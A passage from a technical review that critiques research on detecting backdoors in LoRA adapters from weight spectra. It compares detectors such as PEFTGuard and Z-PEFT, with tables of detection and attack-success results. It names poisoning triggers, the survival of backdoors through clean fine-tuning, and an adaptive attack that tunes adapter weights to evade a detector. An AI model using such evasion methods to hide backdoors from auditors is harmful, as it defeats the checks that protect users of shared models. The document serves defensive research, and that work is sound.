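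The theorem does not cover poisoned data, and real language models do not meet its assumptions. Balzano and colleagues note that the theory of such low-rank structure is almost entirely limited to linear networks. However, their experiments show similar structure in networks with nonlinear layers, including two image classifiers, where training changed a small part of the spectrum of a late layer and left most of it nearly unchanged. They also cite work in which the rank of each layer's gradient falls towards one as training converges, and they report that deeper layers tend to have more low-rank structure than shallow ones. Auditors should therefore expect fairly concentrated deltas in the late layers of clean models too.

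Shuttleworth and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) provide more direct evidence about language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six ordinary classification tasks and analysed existing fine-tunes of LLaMA2-7B on code and mathematics. For each weight matrix, they compared the singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a cut-off. LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the ten leading singular vectors, at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in LLaMA2-7B, while full fine-tuning almost never did.

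A strong new direction is therefore a normal result of LoRA. A strong direction in a full fine-tune is not necessarily suspicious either, because these singular vectors belong to the whole weight matrix rather than to the delta. A concentrated change along one of the matrix's original directions would not count as an intruder.

Ordinary training choices also affect the number of intruders. Higher learning rates produced more of them, with similar final task accuracy. Larger training sets also produced more, up to a point, while the random seed made no difference. Freezing A and training only B sharply reduced the number, which Shuttleworth and colleagues explain by noting that multiplying two matrices exaggerates the differences between their singular values. If a researcher trained poisoned adapters at a higher learning rate than clean ones, the learning rate alone might explain a spectral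 difference between them.

The same experiments show how little rank an ordinary task needs. Rank-one adapters, whose leading share is always 1, came close to full fine-tuning on all six tasks:

| Task | Accuracy, rank one | Accuracy, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 62.8% | 65.8% |
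| SIQA (social common sense) | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 68.7% | 68.9% |

None of these tasks involves a trigger, yet one direction per matrix is enough for them. A backdoor's simplicity therefore doesn't distinguish it from the everyday tasks people fine-tune small models for.

A dominant direction may not carry the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. In a rank-8 adapter for the duplicate-question task, Shuttleworth and colleagues halved the strongest intruder in each matrix. Accuracy fell by 0.6 per cent, while the damage that fine-tuning had done to general language modelling fell by 45 per cent. Most of what those directions did at full strength was apparently a side effect, so an auditor who finds a strong direction still has to work out what it does.

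### Luong and Chen on backdoors that survive clean training

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues base their adapter detector on the idea that simple mappings from trigger to response dominate the weight update, for which they cite *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, Findings of ACL 2026). Luong and Chen instead study why a backdoor already present in a pretrained model survives LoRA fine-tuning on clean data, and the weight update they analyse comes from that clean fine-tuning.

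Luong and Chen planted backdoors in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and a LLaMA model by full fine-tuning with 1,500 poisoned examples. One trigger was the rare string "mn" and the other was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Each poisoned model started with an attack success rate above 95 per cent. After clean LoRA training on film-review sentiment, BERT still responded to "mn" 99.7 per cent of the time. Full fine-tuning brought this down to 77.6 per cent, and in other settings it ranged from 9 to 100 per cent, so it was not a dependable cure either. (They took these baseline figures from earlier work by other researchers.)

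Their explanation has two parts, strength and alignment. For a linear classifier, let σ_pre be the largest singular value of the poisoned weights and σ_Δ that of the clean LoRA update, which the user multiplies by a constant s. Three numbers describe how these matrices act on the margin between the correct label and the attacker's label:

- ρ_bd is how strongly the poisoned weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's label, as a fraction of the most they could
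- ρ_cl is how strongly the update pushes the clean input towards the correct label, on the same scale
- ρ_tr limits how much adding the trigger can change the update's effect

If ρ_cl is greater than ρ_tr, the correct label wins on the triggered input whenever

s > ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_pre / σ_Δ

In a hypothetical example where σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.6 and ρ_tr is 0.1, the update needs s above 20, whereas the usual settings in the experiments give s = 1 or 2. Raising ρ_tr to 0.35 doubles the threshold to 40. The update only has to strengthen the correct answer until it outweighs the attacker's, without identifying the backdoor and cancelling it.

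The printed proof has a small gap because it treats the backdoor's push as at most ρ_bd, when the assumption is that the push is at least ρ_bd. The result holds if ρ_bd is the exact strength of the push, or if one replaces it with its maximum value of 1, which raises the threshold.

The evidence for the strength part is fairly good. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA updates was far below that of the pretrained weights in every layer. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished LoRA update for LLaMA, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as the formula predicts. At s = 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell.

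This can be consistent with the strong new directions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found in LoRA models, because the starting points were different. Luong and Chen's models had already learned closely related tasks before LoRA training began. One poisoned BERT classified product reviews with 86 per cent accuracy before training on any of them, so the update needed to change little. A direction can also be among a matrix's ten strongest and still be far weaker than the strongest.

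The evidence for alignment with trigger-sensitive directions is weaker. Luong and Chen measured alignment by taking the leading singular vector of each LoRA update and finding its highest cosine similarity with the top 32 singular vectors of the poisoned weights. The result was low but not zero. Those 32 vectors are the strongest directions of the whole pretrained matrix, and nobody showed that any of them responds to the trigger. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions, the width of BERT-large, would also have a highest similarity of about 0.07 with 32 perpendicular vectors.

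They then built a modified version of LoRA called RoRA. It randomly drops some pretrained weights during training so that the update has to learn more of the clean task, penalises overlap between the update and the pretrained singular directions, and afterwards scales the update up in the top three layers to match the strength of the pretrained weights. On film-review sentiment, the attack success rates were as follows:

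| Model and trigger | Plain LoRA | Dropping weights only | Overlap penalty only | Full RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 99.7% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1% | 65.7% | 93.8% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 100% | 23.0% | 77.5% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% | 12.8% | 98.4% | 11.9% |

The overlap penalty by itself did almost nothing against the sentence trigger, although it is the part of RoRA that most directly targets alignment. RoRA also did less well on a grammar task, where the sentence trigger still worked 60 per cent of the time in BERT and 75 per cent in RoBERTa. The figures for RoRA are the best of several runs, so typical performance is probably somewhat worse.

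Luong and Chen don't examine the spectrum of the weight difference between a poisoned model and the clean model it came from, which is the measurement needed for detection. They therefore don't show that a trigger mapping dominates that difference. They do find that clean updates are weak, but only relative to the pretrained weights, and a poisoned adapter might be just as weak by that standard.

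The paper has a more direct consequence for an auditor whose base model is poisoned. If someone fine-tunes that model with LoRA on clean data, the backdoor can survive almost intact while the delta contains only the clean task. Subtracting the base also subtracts the backdoor, so even a perfect analysis of the delta would miss it.

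## Classifying adapters by their singular-value spectra

When the base model is clean and the adapter is poisoned, the backdoor must be in the weight delta. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested whether an adapter's singular values are enough to detect it. Without running the model, their detector reduces each LoRA adapter to 20 numbers and learns from labelled clean and poisoned adapters which numbers are associated with a backdoor.

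### From four matrices to one score

The detector uses only layer 21. It computes five statistics for the delta of each of that layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), giving 20 numbers in total. The statistics are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the leading share, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis of the entries.

The detector then standardises each number by subtracting its average over a calibration set and dividing by its standard deviation. If leading shares in the calibration set average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, a share of 0.30 becomes 2. Logistic regression combines the standardised numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

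score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z is the list of 20 numbers, and the calibration adapters determine the 20 weights w and the constant b. The rule is linear inside the exponent, so it can use a high leading share in the value matrix as evidence of a backdoor, but it can't limit this to cases where the norm is low.

If the clean and poisoned calibration scores don't overlap, the cut-off is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. For example, if those scores are 0.60 and 0.80, the cut-off is 0.65. If the scores overlap, the cut-off is the value that maximises the share of poisoned adapters caught minus the share of clean adapters flagged.

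### Perfect separation on three models

For each of three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, the calibration set has 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the test set has 50 of each. The clean adapters were trained on eight public datasets of instructions, questions, mathematics and code. The poisoned adapters were trained to respond to the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", at poison rates of 1, 3 or 5 per cent. On all three models, every poisoned test adapter scored higher than every clean one, for an AUC of 1.

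An earlier version, listed on the ICLR website as *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only Llama and reported 97 per cent accuracy. Its detector summed the four attention deltas and computed five statistics for the result. It correctly classified 49 of 50 clean test adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones. The abstract gives a false positive rate of less than 2 per cent, but one error in 50 clean adapters is exactly 2 per cent.

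Some details of that earlier version also call for caution. Its formula adds the four deltas, but this is impossible in Llama-3.2-3B because the key and value matrices are smaller than the query and output matrices. The current version avoids this problem by keeping the four matrices separate. The earlier version's worked example of a poisoned adapter has a largest singular value of 8.5 and a leading share of 0.92, so the singular values sum to about 9.2. The example gives the Frobenius norm as 12.3, but the norm can never exceed that sum.

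Chance can't explain the perfect separation of 50 backdoored adapters from 50 clean ones on three models, although 50 clean adapters are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. The spectra of the two collections clearly differ, but it is much less certain that the backdoor causes the difference.

### Shape separates better than size

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also measured how well each statistic works by itself. They computed an AUC for each of the four matrices and averaged the four:

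| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Leading share | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

The two measures of size are the weakest statistics on every model, which fits the concentration claim better than the size claim. But the best statistic differs by model: leading share (narrowly) for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma.

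These AUCs ignore direction. If poisoned adapters have lower values than clean ones and the ordinary AUC is 0.2, the table lists it as 0.8. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues score the statistics this way because the direction can flip from one model to another. But the original hypothesis predicts a higher leading share and lower entropy in poisoned adapters. An average of 0.80 for leading share shows that the two groups differ, but not that the poisoned adapters are more concentrated. The direction could even vary between matrices.

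Ignoring direction also raises the score that a useless statistic would get. Pure noise would average about 0.55 rather than 0.5 with 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, and about 0.53 with 400 clean and 100 poisoned. Gemma's 0.570 for the Frobenius norm is therefore not far from what noise would give.

Llama's kurtosis result could reflect either a few unusually large weight changes or a few dominant directions. Leading share reaches only 0.800 on the same model, which slightly favours the first explanation. But kurtosis emphasises the strongest directions more than leading share does, so the gap between the two measures doesn't show which explanation is right.

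The detector's weights also fall on different matrices in each model. They are largest on the value matrix for Qwen, spread over query, output and key for Llama, and mostly on query and value for Gemma. These weights are only a rough guide to each matrix's importance, because leading share and entropy carry much of the same information and logistic regression can split the weight between them in many ways.

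A separate analysis of 2,104 adapters averaged the five statistics over all the matrices in each adapter and compared the resulting lists of five standardised numbers. The average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same model and −0.154 between adapters for different models. Among adapters for different models, pairs of the same type (both clean or both poisoned) were still more similar than mixed pairs. So there is some common pattern, but the base model matters more, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues conclude that there is no universal cluster of poisoned adapters. An auditor therefore needs a labelled calibration set for each base model.

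### The choice of layer 21 and rank 16

The choice of layer came from a sweep over layers and ranks. Each point in the sweep gets a composite score, the average of four quantities:

- the AUC of a probe, a simple classifier for clean and backdoored cases
- the same probe's accuracy
- a measure of how far apart the clean and backdoored distributions are (the symmetric KL divergence)
- the size of the weight change

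Before averaging, each quantity is rescaled so that its lowest value in the sweep is 0 and its highest is 1.

| Layer | Rank | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 8 | 0.61 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.79 |
| 21 | 32 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 16 | 0.74 |

Late layers score much higher than early ones, but the scores are rescaled. A score of 0.07 is close to the worst point tested, so the backdoor may still be detectable there, and 0.79 is not a detector's accuracy. The composite also counts one probe twice. In the earlier version, the probe and the KL divergence were based on the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while running. If that is still so, three of the four quantities don't measure weights, and the fourth measures size, the weaker kind of statistic in the detector. The sweep is therefore fairly weak evidence that late layers have the clearest spectral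 signature.

Rank made less difference. The earlier version argued that rank 8 left too little capacity for a strong backdoor signal, while rank 32 made the backdoor hard to distinguish from ordinary fine-tuning noise. A drop from 0.79 to 0.75 gives little support to the claim about rank 32, and the current version treats rank as secondary.

### What else could separate the two collections

Attributing the perfect separation to backdoors requires knowing that the clean and poisoned adapters were otherwise alike. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets used to train the clean adapters, but they don't state the clean data, training length or learning rate used for the poisoned ones.

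If the poisoned adapters all came from one training script with its own learning rate and number of steps, the detector could separate the collections perfectly from the effects of those settings alone. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that a higher learning rate alone produces more strong new directions in LoRA models. Different training settings could also explain why adapters with a 1 per cent poison rate were as easy to separate as the rest, even though payload words rarely show up in their strongest written direction. If the settings also differed between models, they could explain why the direction of a statistic flips from one model to another.

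A difference in dataset is a less complete explanation. If the poisoned adapters were trained on one of the eight clean datasets, the detector would also have to separate them from clean adapters trained on the same data, which a dataset difference couldn't explain. It could explain the separation if the poisoned adapters were trained on a ninth dataset or a mixture of their own.

The weak results for the Frobenius norm count somewhat against a large difference in training recipe, since much longer training or a much higher learning rate would normally make the whole delta bigger. But the eight clean datasets probably produce a wide range of norms, which could hide such a difference. The AUC of 1 therefore can't be attributed to the trigger, even though none of this shows that the recipes differed.

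The test is also fairly easy in other ways. The payloads are narrow, such as answering "HACKED", which should favour a strong shared direction. The test adapters also use datasets that are in the calibration set. In the earlier version, all 50 clean test adapters came from Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K or SQuADv2. The results therefore don't show how the detector would score a clean adapter for an unfamiliar task, which an auditor of a public hub would meet all the time.

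### Learning from the raw weights instead

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, did more to match the two groups. They drew random subsets of the same task data, poisoned some of them at a rate of 5 per cent, and trained an adapter on each. The resulting public collection, PADBench, has 13,300 adapters for several base models and includes four attacks on news and film-review classification:

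- InsertSent adds a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie
- RIPPLES adds a rare word such as "cf" or "mn"
- Syntactic rewrites the text with a particular sentence structure
- StyleBkd rewrites it in a biblical style

Other adapters in the collection produce toxic replies when the prompt contains "SolidGoldMagikarp" or a sentence that mentions Manchester United.

The PEFTGuard detector stacks the complete query and value deltas from every layer and gives them to a small neural network with a convolutional layer, without computing any spectral statistics. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or just over a billion numbers for each adapter. On that model, accuracy was at least 98 per cent for every LoRA attack and dataset tested, with AUCs from 0.984 to 1. In one of these settings, 100 training adapters were enough for 97 per cent accuracy.

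So clean and poisoned adapters can differ reliably even when they share a task, although a network that takes raw weights as input doesn't show what the difference is. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring weights, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.742, but it fell only to 0.903 with a layer that keeps the largest weight in each neighbourhood. This is weak evidence that some of the signal is in unusually large individual weights, which would also raise kurtosis.

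PEFTGuard may be detecting the poisoned training data rather than a working backdoor. It classified all the test adapters in the Manchester United group correctly, even though their attack success rates vary widely. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a weak backdoor can still do harm. But a detector that also flags adapters whose backdoors hardly work could be picking up the unusual sentence in their training data. A same-prompt control would test this, but Sun and colleagues don't describe one.

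Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against attackers who know about the detector. The attacker trains a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data, then adjusts a backdoored adapter's weights until the copy no longer flags it. In one setting, 86.8 per cent of the adjusted adapters also evaded the original detector. Their average attack success rate fell from 99.9 to 57 per cent, while their clean accuracy hardly changed (from 97.1 to 97.0 per cent). With a gentler adjustment, the attack success rate stayed at 94 per cent and 34 per cent of the adapters evaded the detector. Sun and colleagues consider this trade-off a considerable drawback for the attacker. That seems a little optimistic, because an attacker can make many adapters and publish only one that evades the copy and still works.

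### Attacks the detector has not seen

All the near-perfect results so far come from detectors tested on the same kinds of backdoor they were trained on. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one news-classification attack and tested it on another, the AUC ranged from 0.662 to 0.986, and accuracy was usually between 50 and 65 per cent, where 50 is chance. The detector often still ranked poisoned adapters above clean ones, but its learned cut-off was wrong for the new attack.

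*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026), an August preprint, makes such tests its main subject. It returns to spectral statistics but computes them separately for each attention head. Heads are the parallel parts of an attention layer, and each has its own slice of the query and value matrices. For each slice, *Z-PEFT* records the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including leading share, entropy, effective rank, stable rank and the kurtosis of the singular values (not of the matrix entries). It does the same for the sum of each head's query and value slices.

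For a Llama-2-7B adapter, with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, this gives 49,152 numbers, which again go into logistic regression. The training set has far fewer adapters than that, so only results on adapters outside it are informative.

In the main comparison, each detector trains on three of the four PADBench news attacks and is tested on the fourth. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped PEFTGuard's training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues had already published a version of PEFTGuard that handles attacks not seen in training better. It trains the network to place adapters with the same label close together, then averages the parameters of three such networks. The comparison includes its results, although the test adapters may not be exactly the same. The last column shows the results Pitzalis and colleagues got with the five-number detector from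 the earlier version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' work.

| Unseen attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24 hours | PEFTGuard, stronger version | Five-number detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |

Z-PEFT clearly beats the time-limited version of PEFTGuard but not the stronger version, which has an average AUC of 0.963 to Z-PEFT's 0.944. Z-PEFT's advantage over the stronger version is mostly that it needs less time and storage. Its feature extraction and training took about half an hour in total, and it stores 850 adapters in 164 MiB, while PEFTGuard's format takes roughly 4 GiB per adapter.

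The five-number detector did no better than chance overall. It did badly even when trained and tested on the same attack, with an AUC of 0.452 for RIPPLES, 0.413 for Syntactic and 0.640 for StyleBkd, so unfamiliar attacks weren't the main reason. The statistics it takes from layer 21 apparently contain little usable information about these backdoors.

There are several possible reasons. PADBench supplies only query and value deltas, many of its adapters have rank 256 rather than 16, and layer 21 is proportionally earlier in a 32-layer model than in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. Adding the matrices together may also cancel the signal. Another possibility is that the detector worked on its original benchmark because the clean and poisoned adapters there differed in more than the backdoor. Testing the current 20-number version on PADBench would help narrow down the cause, but nobody has published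 such a test.

Z-PEFT's success on the same collection suggests that singular values carry a signal when the detector processes many layers and heads separately. An analysis of its decisions agrees with the feature table from the smaller models. Leading share, kurtosis, entropy and the rank-like statistics contribute most, while norms and individual singular values generally contribute less. The value matrix contributes most overall, but no single layer or head dominates, so the signal is not one strong direction in one place.

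#### When the order reverses

Z-PEFT is nearly perfect on conditions included in its training set, with an AUC of 0.9986 on a mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and adapter methods. Its accuracy of 98 per cent is less useful to an auditor, because Pitzalis and colleagues set the cut-off using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set. Leaving a condition out of training sometimes makes little difference. When they held out one rank at a time within the Manchester United adapters, the AUC stayed at 0.96 or above for ranks from 8 to 2,048.

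The classifier's AUC on the "SolidGoldMagikarp" adapters drops from 1 to 0.635 when similar adapters are left out of the training set. This happens even though the training set includes the Manchester United adapters, which have the same kind of payload and were trained on the same family of instruction data.

The worst case is AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that shifts rank between matrices during training based on each direction's estimated importance. When Z-PEFT was trained only on other adapter methods, its AUC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.263, so it usually scored clean adapters higher than backdoored ones. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA, so every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. Both detectors separate clean from backdoored AdaLoRA adapters perfectly when their training data includes some AdaLoRA adapters.

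AdaLoRA backdoors therefore leave a consistent difference in the weights, but a rule learned from ordinary LoRA scores backdoored AdaLoRA adapters as less suspicious than clean ones. Both research groups suspect that AdaLoRA's changing ranks cause this reversal, but neither tested it. An adapter's configuration file normally lists the fine-tuning method, so an auditor can avoid applying a LoRA detector to AdaLoRA. The auditor has no comparable way to tell whether the detector's score is reliable for an unfamiliar attack.

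## Norm growth in a controlled backdoor experiment

The clean and poisoned adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared may have differed in more than the backdoor. Lelle removed most such differences in a May 2026 preprint. Every adapter in the main experiment starts from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and learns to label a user's prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. All have rank 16, use the same learning rate, and train for 200 steps of 16 examples each.

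The clean training set has 546 examples. To poison it, Lelle copies k of the injection prompts, puts the RFC phrase in front of each copy, labels the copies BENIGN and adds them to the set. The originals keep their correct labels, so the same attack appears with opposite labels depending on whether the trigger is there. Since the number of training steps is fixed, poisoned adapters don't train longer than clean ones.

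The main comparison is between 4 clean adapters with different seeds and 30 poisoned ones, three for each k from 15 to 24, or 2.7 to 4.2 per cent of the training data. The average attack success rate is 31 per cent at k = 15 and 94 per cent at k = 24. Accuracy on ordinary prompts is about 95 to 97 per cent throughout.

### A gap of one per cent

Lelle computed 19 candidate statistics for each adapter and measured how well each one separates clean adapters from poisoned ones. The best was the spread of normalised Frobenius norms across the 196 modules, with an AUC of 1.000. This spread ranges from 1.024 to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ in the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ in the poisoned ones.

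Luck is an unlikely explanation. If poisoning had no effect on the statistic, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values about once in 46,000 tries, or at most once in 2,400 after correcting for picking the best of 19 features. However, the 30 poisoned adapters share only three seeds, so they count as fewer than 30 independent trials.

The gap between the groups is about a third of the clean group's range, but the preprint wrongly describes it as roughly ten times the clean group's spread. The highest clean value and the lowest poisoned value differ by 0.010 × 10⁻⁴, about 1 per cent of the values themselves, while the clean values span 0.028 × 10⁻⁴. Lelle also chose the feature and set the cut-off on the same 34 adapters, without a separate test set.

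Several other measures did almost as well as the spread. The average norm of the MLP modules and the ratio of attention norms to MLP norms each ranked 119 of the 120 clean–poisoned pairs correctly, and the average norm over all modules ranked 118 correctly. So there is little reason to prefer the spread to a plain average.

The standard deviation of the norms rises with their overall size, but growth in size explains only part of the increase here. Averaged over the seven types of matrix, norms grew by about 1.7 per cent from clean to poisoned, while the standard deviation grew by about 4.4 per cent. Differences between the types account for only about a fifth of the increase in variance. The rest must come from some layers growing more than others, but the published growth figures are by type rather than by layer.

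### Poisoned data without a working backdoor

A few extra adapters, most of them outside the main comparison, show what the statistic responds to. Lelle trained single adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few to install the backdoor:

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Norm spread (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.024 to 1.052 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.113 |
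| 15 | 31% | 1.072 to 1.086 |
| 20 | 73% | 1.078 to 1.088 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.133 |

All three poisoned adapters without a working backdoor have a spread above the highest clean value. The one trained on 10 poisoned examples responds to the trigger no more often than a clean adapter does, yet its spread is higher than that of any listed adapter trained on 15 or 20. The spread appears to reflect poisoned training data rather than a working backdoor, and the same may be true of PEFTGuard.

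Lelle sees this as a benefit because the weights can reveal an unreliable backdoor that behavioural tests would miss. That is true for some of the adapters. A behavioural test with no RFC phrases among its prompts missed six poisoned adapters on at least one of its two measures, and the norm spread detected all six. But the result also weakens the case that the norm growth is the backdoor.

The weights may have grown for a simpler reason, either because the training data contained an unusual phrase or because it gave nearly identical prompts opposite labels. The experiment does not include a control for either explanation. A same-prompt control would test the first, and a control that adds mislabelled copies without the trigger could test the second.

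### The matrices that grow and the ones that matter

At 1.5 billion weights, norms grew most in the MLP, by 2.91 per cent for the gate matrices, 2.61 per cent for the up matrices and 1.87 per cent for the down matrices. In attention, they grew by 1.40 per cent for the output matrices, 1.14 per cent for the key, 0.87 per cent for the query and 0.40 per cent for the value.

An earlier version of the preprint took this to mean that the backdoor runs through the gate matrices. Lelle then tested this with activation patching, which replaces part of one model's internal computation with the corresponding part of another's. The test used one clean adapter, one adapter whose training data included 25 poisoned examples, and 30 injection prompts that began with the trigger.

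Lelle recorded the outputs of one type of matrix at a time in the clean model and substituted them into the poisoned model over four consecutive layers. If the backdoor depends on the outputs being replaced, the attack should fail. A 28-layer model has 25 such four-layer windows. Without any substitution, the attack succeeded on 73 per cent of these prompts.

| Matrix | Norm growth | Lowest attack success | Average over 25 windows | Windows below 30% |
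|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.40% | 47% | 61% | 0 |
| Gate | 2.91% | 10% | 37% | 6 |
| Down | 1.87% | 3% | 28% | 13 |

The down matrices had the largest effect, although they grew less than the gate matrices. The most effective windows for both were in the middle to late layers, 17 to 20 for gate and 18 to 21 for down (counting from zero). Lelle dropped the gate explanation and now attributes the trigger response to the MLP in those layers as a whole.

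That broader conclusion is reasonable for this one pair of adapters, but the ranking of down above gate is partly built into the test. The down matrix is the last step of the MLP, so replacing its output replaces everything the MLP contributes, including the effects of the gate and up matrices. Replacing the gate's output leaves the up matrix's contribution in place. Down would therefore probably rank above gate even if its own weight delta contributed nothing to the backdoor. A fairer test would swap the weight deltas of one matrix type at a time, rather than the outputs.

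The best windows for gate and down also differ by only two prompts out of 30, and the other four types of matrix weren't patched. The value matrices aren't quite the "clean negative control" that Lelle calls them, since patching them at one point reduced the attack's successes from 22 prompts to 14.

A large change in a weight matrix still doesn't establish that the behaviour depends on it. Similarly, in full fine-tunes with a different task, Khilar restored every weight that the trigger search examines to its base value, and the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

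### Is the concentration claim rejected?

Lelle concludes that the data are decisive evidence against the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction. Most features that compare the strongest direction with the rest have AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, and poisoned adapters score higher on some of these features and lower on others.

These scores are about what uninformative features would produce, so they show no sign of a dominant direction. With 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters, an uninformative feature would average an AUC of about 0.62 when scored in whichever direction gives the higher value. But the test is too small to exclude a moderate effect. If the true AUC were 0.8, about what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report for leading share, a result of 0.64 would be only about one and a half standard errors too low.

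Other features in the same table support a milder form of the concentration claim. The average spectral entropy of the MLP modules is lower in the poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.917, which means that 110 of 120 poisoned-clean pairs are in the order the claim predicts. Entropy over all modules (AUC 0.808) and the participation ratio (AUC 0.775) are also lower in the poisoned adapters. These results are weaker than the norm results, and one good score among 19 candidates is weaker evidence than it would be if only that feature had been tested. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a decisive rejection of the claim.

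Entropy can fall without any increase in the leading share. For example, strengthening the second direction of a made-up spectrum from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (4, 4, 2, 1) lowers the entropy from 1.28 to 1.26 and the leading share from 0.40 to 0.36. A backdoor that strengthens one of the upper directions other than the top one could therefore produce the pattern in these adapters.

The norm growth is also consistent with such a direction. Suppose the poisoned gate delta is the clean one plus an unrelated part whose norm is x times as large. The total norm then grows by a factor of √(1 + x²), so growth of 2.91 per cent means x is about 0.24. In a rank-16 delta with equal gains, each direction has a norm 0.25 times the total. The backdoor could therefore add the equivalent of one average-strength direction to each gate matrix without that direction being the largest.

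Averaging over all 196 modules could hide a larger change in a few of them. If the leading share rose from 0.20 to 0.30 in four matrices and nowhere else, the average would rise by only 0.002. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence against a dominant new direction in most modules, but much weaker evidence against one in a few modules, or against a direction that is isolated without being dominant.

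### At seven billion weights the separation disappears

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with the same data, trigger and settings. This group has 4 clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones, three each for k = 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 and one each for k = 20, 25, 35 and 50. The attack is easier at this size. Ten poisoned examples give an average success rate of 85 per cent, and fifteen give 96 per cent.

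The signature in the weights nevertheless almost disappears. The norm spread ranges from 5.78 to 6.32 × 10⁻⁵ in clean adapters and from 5.73 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵ in poisoned ones. Eleven of the 19 poisoned adapters fall below the highest clean one, and the AUC is 0.645. The best feature, average MLP norm, has an AUC of 0.697, with 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters above the clean maximum. With groups this small, an uninformative feature would have an average AUC of about 0.63.

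Lelle compares the models by dividing the average shift from clean to poisoned by the standard deviation of the clean group. At 1.5 billion weights, the shift is 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ and the standard deviation is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of about 4.2. At 7 billion, the shift is nearly nine times smaller, at 0.53 × 10⁻⁶, and the standard deviation is roughly twice as large, at 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the ratio falls to about 0.26.

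Most of that noise depends on the random seed. Adapters trained with seed 1 have norm spreads of 5.73 to 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ across all poison levels, including zero, while those trained with seed 42 have spreads of 6.23 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. The seed therefore predicts an adapter's norm spread better than poisoning does. Lelle attributes this to the random starting values of the LoRA factors, but the seed also sets the order of the training examples, and no experiment separates the two effects.

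Even the small remaining shift may be mostly due to the seed. All four adapters with 20 or more poisoned examples use seed 42, which gives high values even without poisoning. When these four are excluded, the poisoned adapters average 6.14 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 6.13 × 10⁻⁵ for clean adapters. However, the seed-42 adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples reached 6.40 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵, higher than any clean adapter. Comparing adapters with the same seed might recover some signal, but an auditor rarely knows the seed or the full training recipe.

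As a next step, Lelle suggests subtracting the average of several clean adapters. Subtracting it from the final score would shift every adapter's score by the same amount and leave the AUC unchanged. The subtraction would have to be done module by module, before computing the spread.

The 7B values are also about 40 per cent lower than the 1.5B ones. Lelle reads this as a sign that the larger model needs smaller changes, but that is doubtful because the normalisation divisor for a query matrix is 2.3 times larger in the 7B model. The average weight changes less there, but the total change per matrix is probably larger.

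### Another model family and other ranks

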